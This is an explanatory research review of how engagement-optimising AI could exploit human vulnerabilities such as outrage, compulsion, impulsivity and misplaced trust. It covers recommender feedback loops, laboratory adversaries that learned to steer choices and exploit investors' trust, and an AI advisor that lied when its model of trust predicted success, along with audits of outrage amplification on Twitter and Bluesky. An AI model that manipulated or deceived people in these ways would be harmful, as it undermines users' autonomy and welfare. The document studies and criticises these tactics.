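# Human attention vulnerabilities that engagement-optimising AI could exploit: outrage, compulsion, risk-taking and paranoid thinking

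## What an attention vulnerability is and how an engagement optimiser finds it

Most large social networks and video sites are free to use. They make their money by selling people's attention to advertisers, so a service that holds people for longer has more to sell. In *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) trace the term for this business, "attention economy", to Herbert Simon, who pointed out in 1971 that plentiful information makes attention scarce.

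A service can log engagement (clicks, viewing time, replies, shares, return visits and messages sent), but nobody can log attention itself. Some design researchers use "engagement" more broadly, to mean how deeply a person is invested in an interaction, including emotionally. The narrow meaning is the one that applies to software, because a program can only raise a number that somebody records.

Engagement optimisation means choosing or generating content to raise that number, measured or predicted. One method is the A/B test. A company tries two versions of a feature on large groups of users and keeps the one that produces more engagement. A recommender system selects and orders items for each user separately, based on predictions of what that user will do. For example, X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. For every candidate post, a neural network predicts the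 probability of several kinds of engagement, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those probabilities. X's engineers removed every hand-written feature, so the network works from the user's history of engagement. X announced the release on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

### Traits, states and groups

An attention vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state that makes it hard for a person to choose freely what to attend to, and that a system can use to raise engagement. The idea comes from Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023). *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* defines a person as vulnerable if a permanent or momentary psychological characteristic makes it particularly difficult to choose autonomously and to act with the consequences fully in view. This covers both a trait such as an anxiety disorder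 and a state such as feeling anxious for an evening.

The definition includes states, so it covers far more people than a list of diagnoses would. CFG's *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank report, describes vulnerability as a gradient that includes every user, and says that isolation, a crisis or a major life change can move a person along it. Legal safeguards written for clinical or demographic categories will tend to miss people whose vulnerability comes from such circumstances.

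Exploitation means raising a person's engagement through a vulnerability, against what they would choose on reflection. It can happen without anyone intending it. A compulsive gambler who watches cookery videos all evening has a vulnerability, but the videos do not exploit it.

Strümke and colleagues pair a number of states with settings in which they could matter. Four of the pairs recur in the research on engagement:

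| State | Example of a condition with this state | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Low impulse control | Schizophrenia | In-game purchases |
| Raised risk-taking | Bipolar disorder | Online gambling |
| Extreme mistrust | Schizophrenia | Conspiracy content |
| Excessive fear or worry | Generalised anxiety disorder | A continuous stream of negative news |

The pairs are meant as illustrations. Each is a hypothesis about where to look and needs its own evidence that a real system makes the connection. The conditions are also examples, since many people without a diagnosis are impulsive or suspicious.

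Some vulnerabilities are common to people in general and do their harm in groups. People pay special attention to moral and emotional material, news about their own side and people who seem prestigious. An article in Scientific American explains that noticing those who break moral norms helps a community sanction them and so maintain cooperation. Moral and emotional language is also associated with more sharing. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found about 20% more retweets for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) pooled the available studies and found a smaller effect of 12 or 13% more sharing per word. These figures measure what people share and do not isolate any effect of ranking algorithms.

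People also learn norms from the behaviour they see. Someone who sees twenty furious posts about a subject will reasonably conclude that many people are furious and that fury is acceptable. If a feed picked the posts because fury gets replies, that conclusion is wrong, and even a reader with no special weakness for outrage can misjudge what other people feel and accept. Prestige is also an unreliable cue on social media, because people can fake it.

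### How a vulnerability gets into the predictions

A company can deliberately look for vulnerable people. Strümke and colleagues cite 2017 press reports of a leaked Facebook document about models that picked out users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". An engagement optimiser can reach the same people through a series of ordinary steps, without any such search.

The service shows items to users and logs what they do. Engineers then train a model to predict the next response from past responses. People who share a vulnerability, such as low impulse control, tend to act alike in certain settings. This leaves a statistical trace, even though no field in the data records the vulnerability and no single behaviour reveals it. Depression, for instance, can show in irregular sleep, less movement and the wording of messages. If the data contain such a trace, and it helps to predict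 clicks or time spent, training will favour a model that uses it. The ranking step then puts the items with the highest predicted engagement on top, the user responds, and the response goes into the next round of training data.

Strümke and colleagues say that the vulnerability has become "entangled" with the optimisation target. Their example is a depressed user who lingers on sad and hopeless posts. The system shows the user more of them, using the same procedure that gives a keen cook ever more specific taco recipes. This is harmless for the cook, but it may make the depressed user's illness worse while engagement goes up.

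Researchers can observe part of this loop from outside. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns by trial and error which interactions, such as likes, push TikTok's recommendations towards a chosen kind of content. In eight experiments, the program steered the feed towards particular topics and sentiments. This supports the idea that interactions alone can shape the feed. The experiments can't show whether the feed harms people, because the program had no moods or disorders.

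The step inside the model is much harder to see. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist, says in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X's released code is less transparent than one might assume, because a trained model now controls the selection. Earlier versions contained preferences that a reader could find in the code. A learned association, such as one between sleeplessness and frightening news, would not appear there, so Strümke and colleagues propose testing the model itself.

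A calculation with invented numbers shows why the steps lead to this result. A service has 1,000 users, of whom 20 have a gambling problem, and it shows each user one item a day. An ordinary item holds any user's attention for 5 minutes. A casino item holds the attention of the 20 users with a gambling problem for 60 minutes and that of the other users for 1 minute.

| What the service shows | Minutes from the 980 | Minutes from the 20 | Total |
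|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items to everyone | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Casino items to everyone | 980 | 1,200 | 2,180 |
| Whichever item holds each user longer | 4,900 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

If the service must show everyone the same thing, ordinary items produce far more engagement overall, and the gamblers are safe because they are few. Personalisation removes that protection. Total engagement rises by 22%, and the gamblers, who are 2% of users, now supply a fifth of it.

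The service can find the 20 with little loss of use. If it shows everybody a casino item for one day, it loses 2,820 minutes, which the 1,100 extra minutes a day from personalisation make up within three days. No one at the company has to think about gambling. A manager who looks at the average sees it rise from 5 minutes to 6.1, which could pass for a modest improvement in quality, but for 20 people use has gone up twelvefold. CFG makes the same criticism of research that correlates total screen time with average wellbeing: a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few.

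The calculation shows how an optimiser concentrates on whoever responds most, but not whether they would wish to respond that way. If the 20 loved chess instead of having a gambling problem, and the casino items were chess videos, every figure would stay the same, but they would be delighted customers.

### What people do, what they say and what they enjoy

Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's behaviour seems to show they want. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Engagement optimisation relies on revealed preference, often with good intentions, because a service's operators see what users do but rarely learn how they feel about it afterwards.

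*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away. The same inference would probably be right if the bowl had held salad.

Their mathematical model splits each user in two. A reflective self gets an average benefit *v* from each item, gives up *W* (the value of doing something else), and after each item is still interested with probability *q*. A fast self reaches for the next item with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. A session then has two phases. For 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, the user gains *v* − *W* per item. After that the reflective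 self has had enough, but the fast self carries on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. Adding up:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 (values chosen for convenience), a user who faces no moreishness consumes 5 items and gains 5 units of benefit. Suppose the service then changes its content and the average session grows to 6 items. If the new content kept the reflective self interested for longer (*q* = 5/6), the benefit rose to 6. If it was only more moreish (*p* = 1/2), the benefit fell to 4. Session length is the same in both cases, so an engineer who has only that figure cannot tell which change took place.

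If *p* rises further, to 5/6, the session reaches 10 items and the benefit falls to zero. Above 5/6, the reflective self does better by staying away, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

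The platform in this model aims only to make users happy, but it harms them because it treats their behaviour as evidence of what they prefer, so exploitation can occur without greed. The model also allows for moreish items to be the more valuable ones, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before diverging. The model is theoretical and assumes, among other things, that users can estimate fairly well what a visit will be worth to them.

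*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides the roles differently, with the reflective system deciding whether to engage with an item and the fast system deciding for how long. It examines how much foresight users need to train the algorithm towards their own interests. Users whose vulnerability is a lack of foresight may not have enough to do this.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared behaviour with stated preference in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight further posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar material they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable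 ones, but in the mock feed they did not engage significantly more with reliable sources.

The study describes the gap well, but it doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded people who showed none. They also told participants to react instinctively while a timer ran, which encourages impulsive responses.

Psychologists of addiction make a different distinction, between wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that the brain's dopamine system makes us want a reward but does not produce the pleasure of having it. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate voluntarily, but they still made normal facial expressions of enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. In another experiment, cocaine users insisted that salt water and a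 cocaine dose too weak to feel were both worthless, yet they pressed the button for the cocaine more often. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes wanting progressively stronger in susceptible people without changing liking.

Robinson and Berridge call the result motivational compulsion. The urge influences the person's choice without physically forcing them to act, so someone may resist it many times and then give in. This fits compulsive use of a service, meaning use that continues although the person wants, or has tried, to cut back.

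It is less certain whether the theory extends from drugs to apps. The researchers who proposed it now accept that some behavioural addictions, including gambling, show a similar pattern in brain scans, but there is less evidence for social media. Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, asked 411 young adults how much they enjoyed social media and how strong their urges to use it were. When the statistical model included both, urges predicted signs of problematic use much more strongly than enjoyment did (standardised coefficients of 0.38 and 0.09). The same was true of how often people checked social media, but enjoyment predicted hours of use slightly better than urges did (0.17 against 0.16).

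So the gap between wanting and liking may show up in how often people check, and much less in how long they stay. But these findings rest on self-reports from a single moment. The question about strong desires to check one's phone is also similar to a question about being preoccupied with social media, which is a symptom on the scale of problematic use. The study's less conscious measure of wanting, the speed at which people "approached" social media logos on a screen, did not predict problematic use.

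### The case that the system serves what people want

Another plausible explanation for nearly everything above is that people engage with what they want and the recommender is good at finding it. Chess players are shown chess and choose to come back for more. What people say in surveys may be a less accurate guide to what they want than their behaviour, since it is easy to tell a researcher that you would like more science news. Even *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), which describes a system for re-ordering feeds by users' own values, acknowledges that what people want to see may not match the values they hold.

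People also misjudge their own compulsions. In Wadsley and Ihssen's sample, 30% believed they were addicted to social media, while 6% reached the threshold on the standard scale. Services do respond to complaints to some extent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the ranking formula Twitter released in 2023 gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet", and describes this as a good thing.

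This explanation is probably right for much ordinary use, but it fails as a general rule because it treats the crisps and the salad alike. A service that can observe only behaviour may also serve people less well than it could. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a platform where most users like popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, and finds that optimising engagement can substantially reduce the benefit to users. If the platform is patient enough, a policy that takes user benefit into account comes close to the best possible result for both engagement and benefit.

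More engagement is what both explanations predict, so it cannot decide between them. Several other observations can:

- **Reflection.** People who are getting what they want should still endorse it the next day, and should keep the engagement ranking when someone offers them another. Kim and colleagues' participants built feeds that resembled an engagement ranking even less than random ones did, but they were choosing for an imaginary person, and the ranking they compared was not personalised.
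- **Attempts to stop.** Failed efforts to cut down, or a willingness to pay for limits, are hard to square with contented use.
- **Enjoyment.** If use grows and pleasure does not, wanting has probably come loose from liking.
- **Concentration.** If the extra engagement comes mainly from people with a particular trait, and shrinks when the service stops optimising for it, the trait is doing some of the work. Chess players would pass this test as well, so it needs one of the others beside it.

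None of these is conclusive alone. People can claim regret they don't feel, and they sometimes try to give up things they love. An experiment in which researchers change the ranking and then ask users about the outcome is stronger evidence than any correlation, but outsiders can seldom run one on a commercial service.

The evidence varies a great deal from one product to the next, so each case has to answer the same four questions:

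1. What did the system optimise? It might be clicks, minutes, trades or approval, and sometimes only the company knows.
2. Which trait or state was involved, and did anyone measure it in the users or merely infer it from the content?
3. What shows exploitation and not choice?
4. Who was affected: most users slightly, a few users badly, or a group through what its members came to believe about one another?

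## An AI trained to steer people's choices in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment, researchers know what the system optimises because they choose it, and they can measure how far people's choices move. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, appear to be the first to train an AI to steer choices and then show that it worked on real people. Their participants pressed buttons for a few cents while a program decided what happened after each press.

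### Practice against a model of the person

Dezfouli and colleagues call the program an adversary, whatever its goal. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error towards a higher total of a numerical reward. This can take hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, far more than anyone could run with paid volunteers, so they divided the work into three stages:

1. People do the task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, learns to predict each person's next choice. This network is the learner model.
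2. The researchers freeze the learner model and let the adversary practise against it. The adversary earns points when the learner model behaves as the researchers want.
3. New people do the task. The learner model now only follows their choices and updates its summary, which the adversary uses to decide what each person meets next.

The first stage of training minimises −Σ log π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the choice a person made, and the sum runs over all people and choices. The formula has no term for motives, moods or biases, so the adversary can use only weaknesses that showed in people's choices. The networks were also tiny, with at most ten cells.

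The first stage needs only logs of ordinary behaviour, and the second can run without people. Researchers have since trained chatbots in a similar way against simulated users.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

The first experiment used a "bandit" task, named after the slot machine. A person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means it earned a cent and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square would pay. Its goal is to make the person pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

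This is difficult because the adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't just reward people for choosing the target and never for choosing the other square.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on choices by 484 people from an earlier study. They then recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The new participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The learner model had chosen it more often when playing against the adversary, 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of people. The learner model may also have been less accurate for reward patterns that nobody had encountered in ordinary play.

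The method works because people see only the result of the choice they make. They do not see a reward on the square they did not pick, but it still uses up one of that square's 25 rewards. The adversary therefore assigns rewards to the target square when the person will probably pick it, and to the other square when the person is unlikely to pick that one.

As an invented example, suppose someone picks the target square 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, then picks the other square 30 times and finds 5. They have found a reward on 29% of their target picks and 17% of their other picks, although the adversary assigned the same number of rewards to both squares.

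In one simulation against the learner model, the adversary starts by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the player has settled there, it "burns" the other square's rewards by assigning them when the player won't see them. It then rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards and hardly changes the player's choices. If the player strays, the adversary rewards the target more often for a few turns. Variable rewards in apps raise a related issue.

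Another simulated player usually went back to the target square after trying the other square without success, so the AI could safely put a reward on the other square on that next turn. The AI learned all of these tactics in training.

The adversary's tactics were also specific to the type of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula that estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every result. This adversary steered Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but the model of human players only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for humans steered Q-learners to the target 55.2% of the time. Training on a standard theory of learning was therefore a poor substitute for training on data about how people choose.

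An analyst who saw only the log of the human experiment would find a clear revealed preference for the target. Asking the participants might not correct this mistake, since the target probably had given them better results. The bandit result is therefore a poor example of a weakness such as compulsion. It depends on people's ordinary habit of learning from results, which serves them well unless something else controls which results they see.

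### Slips and misplaced trust

The second experiment tested impulse control more directly. In a go/no-go task, people press the space bar when they see a "go" shape and hold back when they see a "no-go" shape. Of the 350 trials, 90% were "go". The adversary's goal was to cause as many errors as possible, and it could choose when the no-go shapes appeared but not how many there were.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order, and tested the adversary on 139 others. Errors rose 23%, from 9.5 to 11.7 per person. The adversary put more of the no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. It did not put them all there, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert.

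This adversary received no information about the individual it was steering. It used a tendency that people share, so steering choices does not always require personalisation. The result is also easier to call harmful than the bandit result, because the adversary led people to make more errors when they were trying to avoid them.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant, as "investor", received 20 units of money and could send some to a "trustee", played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the adversary chose whether to return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Its learner model was trained on data from 232 people who had received random repayments and generally invested more after a generous one.

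Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for this game. One, called MAX, was rewarded for the money it kept. In tests with 209 people, it made significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. It began with high repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it returned as much as 75% to encourage larger investments.

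The other adversary, FAIR, lost points at the end for any difference between the two players' total earnings. With 155 people, it left a significantly smaller earnings gap than either random repayment or MAX. When someone invested 10 units, for example, FAIR returned around 30% of the tripled sum, or about 10 units. That left the trustee with about 20 units for the round, and the investor, who had kept 10, also had about 20.

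The same training method produced one AI that exploited people's trust and another that treated them fairly, and the only deliberate difference was the goal. Both began by building trust with high repayments, so anyone who watched only the first few rounds would have had trouble telling them apart.

### Who is easy to steer

Individual results varied widely around the 70% average. In *Attractor Inversion*, presented at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, George, Iyer and colleagues re-analysed the bandit and go/no-go tasks to try to explain these differences. They used networks of only four units, small enough to inspect directly. For each kind of event, such as choosing an option and getting nothing, they calculated a fixed point, which is the preference the model would settle at if that event kept happening.

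In the bandit task, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of one option moved from −0.24 to +1.11 under the adversary, on a log-odds scale where zero means indifference. If positive values favour the option just chosen, the probability of choosing it again rose from about 44% to about 75%. Repeated failure would normally push people slightly away from the option, but under the adversary they would stay with it. George and colleagues found no significant change in the response to rewards, so the adversary seems to have changed only how people react to unrewarded choices.

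About 36% of people resisted. According to George and colleagues, these people were close to indifferent between the two options at baseline. Across the sample, a person's baseline predicted how susceptible they were (*r* = −0.60). This correlation is strong for behavioural research, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained.

Part of this relationship may also be arithmetic. If susceptibility means how far someone's fixed point moved, and everyone ends up in much the same place, then the people who started lowest must have moved furthest. If everyone ended up in exactly the same place, the slope between baseline and movement would be −1, and the reported slope is −0.86. A better test would use the baseline from one session to predict people's choices in another.

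The go/no-go result needs similar caution. People made only about two extra errors each, even though the fixed point for no-go shapes changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32. No-go shapes are rare, so nobody sees a long enough run of them to reach that fixed point.

George and colleagues propose a check based on these measurements. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's behavioural log, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices and flag anyone who had drifted outside the natural range. Finding that range would require data from people whom nobody was steering, who may be hard to find on a service that ranks everything. An app's log also rarely records whether a choice was rewarded. It shows that someone watched a video, but not whether they were glad they did. The check would give a company a list of susceptible users, which it could use to target them instead of protecting them.

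### Other tests on people

Steering people in the bandit task does not require a learner model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the handwritten rule that won them an international competition on the same task, again with 25 rewards for each option. They based it on the theory that people like regularity. At first every second click on the target earns a reward, then every third, and later every fourth or fifth. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again.

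The competition's organisers tested all the entries on 3,521 people. The 262 who faced the winning rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's figure. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but this kind of influence clearly doesn't require a neural network. The advantage of a neural network is that its designers don't need to start with a theory of how people choose. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had to guess that people are drawn to patterns, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues could apply one procedure to three quite different tasks.

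People who were steered in the competition also earned slightly less. Under the winning rule, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average and the others collected 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People who kept exploring may have differed in other ways too, but they were better placed to find the rewards scheduled for the end.

A newer experiment, *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), applies a learned model to advice. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round the students divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and gave the correct answer 75% of the time. For the next fifteen it used a model of the team's trust to decide when to lie. When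 it lied, it backed the wrong answer given by the team member who had been most accurate so far.

Teams scored significantly lower when the assistant used a neural network trained on earlier teams to deceive them. A simpler model from psychology, which modelled people less well, produced a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. The comparison had only 12 or 13 teams on each side. The students learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had made them lose points, and they didn't learn to rely more on their best player.

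Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, instructed chatbots to pursue a hidden goal instead of training them to do so, and had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with them. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with someone, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% for a neutral chatbot. Giving the chatbot a list of established manipulation tactics made almost no difference (41.5%). Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. Because the researchers told the chatbots to manipulate people, the results don't show whether optimisation would lead a capable chatbot to do the same.

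### How far the results carry over

The tasks in the 2020 experiments were all short and paid little. In the bandit task, people received 40 cents for taking part and could win up to 50 cents more. People may think harder about choices that matter to them, or notice over a week something they would miss in ten minutes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in three countries that attach real stakes to conversations about policy, finance and health, but these test persuasion by chatbots, not the gradual shaping of a habit.

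The adversary also had unusual power, because it decided every reward and participants could only choose between two squares. A recommender system can choose which video comes next but cannot make it enjoyable, and its users can close the app. But a recommender system has no budget that forces it to treat two kinds of content equally. It also has months to learn, and enough live users to improve without a learner model.

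Far larger models of this kind now exist for companies that want one. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) discuss Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological tasks. It predicted those choices better than the specialised models for each task. They object that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. That is a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but much less serious in a tool for steering people.

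A more important weakness here is that an adversary needs a model that can play a whole session by itself, which *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found Centaur does badly. For example, when the better-paying option changed halfway through a task, Centaur sometimes failed to switch at all. An adversary trained against such a model could learn tricks that don't work on people.

Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary directly for reaching goals they had chosen, none of which was engagement. The same method could reward an AI for keeping someone watching another minute instead of getting them to pick the target, but better videos might achieve that as well as exploiting a weakness would. The experiments show that an AI can find and use regularities in human choice that nobody pointed out to it, but not that it would use them rather than honest ways of increasing viewing time.

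These experiments also leave out some of the people who might be easiest to exploit. Sabour and colleagues rightly screened out anyone whose health might make the experiment distressing. In the go/no-go task, Dezfouli and colleagues excluded everyone who made 32 or more errors. Pressing the bar every time produces 35 errors, so many of those people were probably not trying, but some may have been people who found it hardest to stop themselves from pressing.

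## Headlines and social media feeds that favour outrage

Between 2013 and 2015, editors at Upworthy, an American site known for emotional headlines, routinely wrote several headlines for the same story and ran randomised A/B tests to see which got the most clicks.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Their data covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which received about 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

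One word makes a tiny difference in absolute terms. Readers clicked about 1.5% of the time, so a relative increase of 2.3% means three or four extra clicks for every 10,000 times a headline is shown. But a site that runs thousands of tests and always keeps the headline with the most clicks will drift towards gloomier headlines, even if no editor chooses this.

When Robertson and colleagues looked at separate emotions, sad words raised the click rate, joyful and fearful words lowered it, and angry words made no detectable difference. Anger may matter more when people reply or share, because they then have an audience. The tests also do not show whether readers were glad they had clicked, which is possible even for bad news because it is sometimes worth reading. Upworthy recorded a choice that takes a second.

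### Ranked posts on Twitter

The effect of a social media feed on its users is harder to determine, because they choose much of its content themselves. Someone whose feed is full of angry posts may simply follow angry people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) designed a test that separates the algorithm's effect from users' own choices.

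In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, which are the posts a reverse-chronological feed would show first. Each user then answered questions about all the posts in random order. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

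The table gives each difference as a number of standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually called small and one of 0.5 SD medium. The "out-group" is the political side a person does not belong to.

| What users reported | Ranked posts compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Animosity towards an out-group | +0.24 SD |
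| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 SD |

Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared with 38% of the newest. Posts from the reader's out-group also made up a larger share of the political posts the algorithm chose (16%) than of the newest ones (11%).

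All this shows that the ranking added anger beyond what people had chosen by following certain accounts. It doesn't yet show exploitation, because the ranking may have given users what they wanted. Someone who follows a politician might like the angriest posts best but have no way to ask for only those.

Across all posts, users said they slightly preferred the ones Twitter's algorithm had picked. Among political posts, where the algorithm had increased anger the most (by 0.75 SD), they preferred the newest ones. Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so their behaviour seems to favour the algorithm despite their stated preference against its political choices.

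Twitter's tests measured total time, so the extra minutes might come from sport, jokes and other posts that users were happy to see. Some people may also enjoy a political fight but not want to admit it in a survey. But the study at least includes users' answers about posts from their own feeds, which neither the Upworthy data nor retweet counts can provide.

### A feed built from stated preferences

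Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed from each user's ten highest-scoring posts. A post scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, and fewer of its posts expressed out-group animosity.

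But the feed became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Asking people what they want can therefore leave in place the hostility they agree with. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking.

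This result complicates the idea that favouring one's own group is a reflex that algorithms exploit. Milli and colleagues contrast it with an earlier study of Facebook that defined groups by race or religion, in which ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may stand by their political loyalties on reflection. If so, a feed that serves those loyalties isn't exploiting anyone in the sense used here, though it may still be bad for politics.

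Milli and colleagues avoided much of the problem simply by putting posts without out-group animosity first when scores were tied. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more posts from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidate posts could probably do better.

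The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The comparison also probably understates the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts they first see in a ranked feed, so past rankings also shape the list of newest posts.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

An audit of one moment can't show what happens after weeks of use. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, tested this on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used the site and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election:

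- **Engagement-based.** The software took posts that had recently drawn the most engagement across Bluesky and picked those most similar to posts the user had engaged with before.
- **Reverse-chronological.** The newest posts came first. The researchers drew them from the general stream of Bluesky posts, so this feed did not depend only on whom the user followed, unlike the one in the Twitter audit.
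- **"Diversified extremity".** This began with the same prediction of engagement, but lowered the score of toxic political posts and of political posts by people who posted more than five times in a day. It raised the score of constructive political posts.

The chronological feed closely matched the mix of posts on Bluesky as a whole. The engagement feed contained substantially more moral, emotional and group-related content, and the third feed was in between. The effects generally grew after the election. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases over the chronological feed were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, puts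 the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply to outrage alone.

The researchers had built the algorithm themselves, so they could look for the source of the toxicity. At its peak, 15.8% of the posts chosen for their popularity across Bluesky were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those chosen from the user's own network, so personalisation was not the main cause. A small number of very active users reacted to extreme posts, and the algorithm then showed those posts to everyone else, unlike the system in the invented example of the gamblers, which exploited a few people's weakness by targeting those same people.

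The third feed reduced toxic and outraged content. This is less surprising given that the scoring formula in the paper's supplement includes a penalty for toxicity, although Kellogg Insight says the algorithm wasn't specifically told to moderate content. Before the experiment, a referee pointed out that such a feed would reduce moralised and emotional content almost mechanically. Brady, who led the study, replied that posts can be moral and emotional without being toxic, as with an apology or a call for collective action.

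### Misread norms

Because people learn norms from what they see, Brady, Doyle and colleagues predicted that the engagement feed would make toxic posts seem more common and more acceptable than they are. They tested this by comparing participants' estimates with the real share of each kind of post on Bluesky, and with how acceptable other participants said they found toxic political posts.

Nearly everyone already had a distorted picture of how common toxic and political posts were. Before the election, people on the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 percentage points and the share of political posts by about 37. People on the engagement feed overestimated both by three or four points less, and after the election the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A correct estimate would score zero on this scale, so these figures show a slightly smaller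 error on the engagement feed, although the supplement describes that feed as reducing accuracy.

The effect on how tolerant participants thought other people were of toxic political posts was clearer, and it also went against the prediction. Participants on the chronological feed judged this tolerance almost correctly, while those on the engagement feed thought others were about five points less tolerant on a 100-point scale, both before and after the election. Northwestern University's account reports the opposite error, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight both report that people underestimated others' tolerance.

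Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, and a reader who sees a fight may conclude that the community disapproves of whoever started it. This explanation is plausible, though the researchers thought of it after seeing the result. If it is right, an angry feed does not simply teach people that anger is normal.

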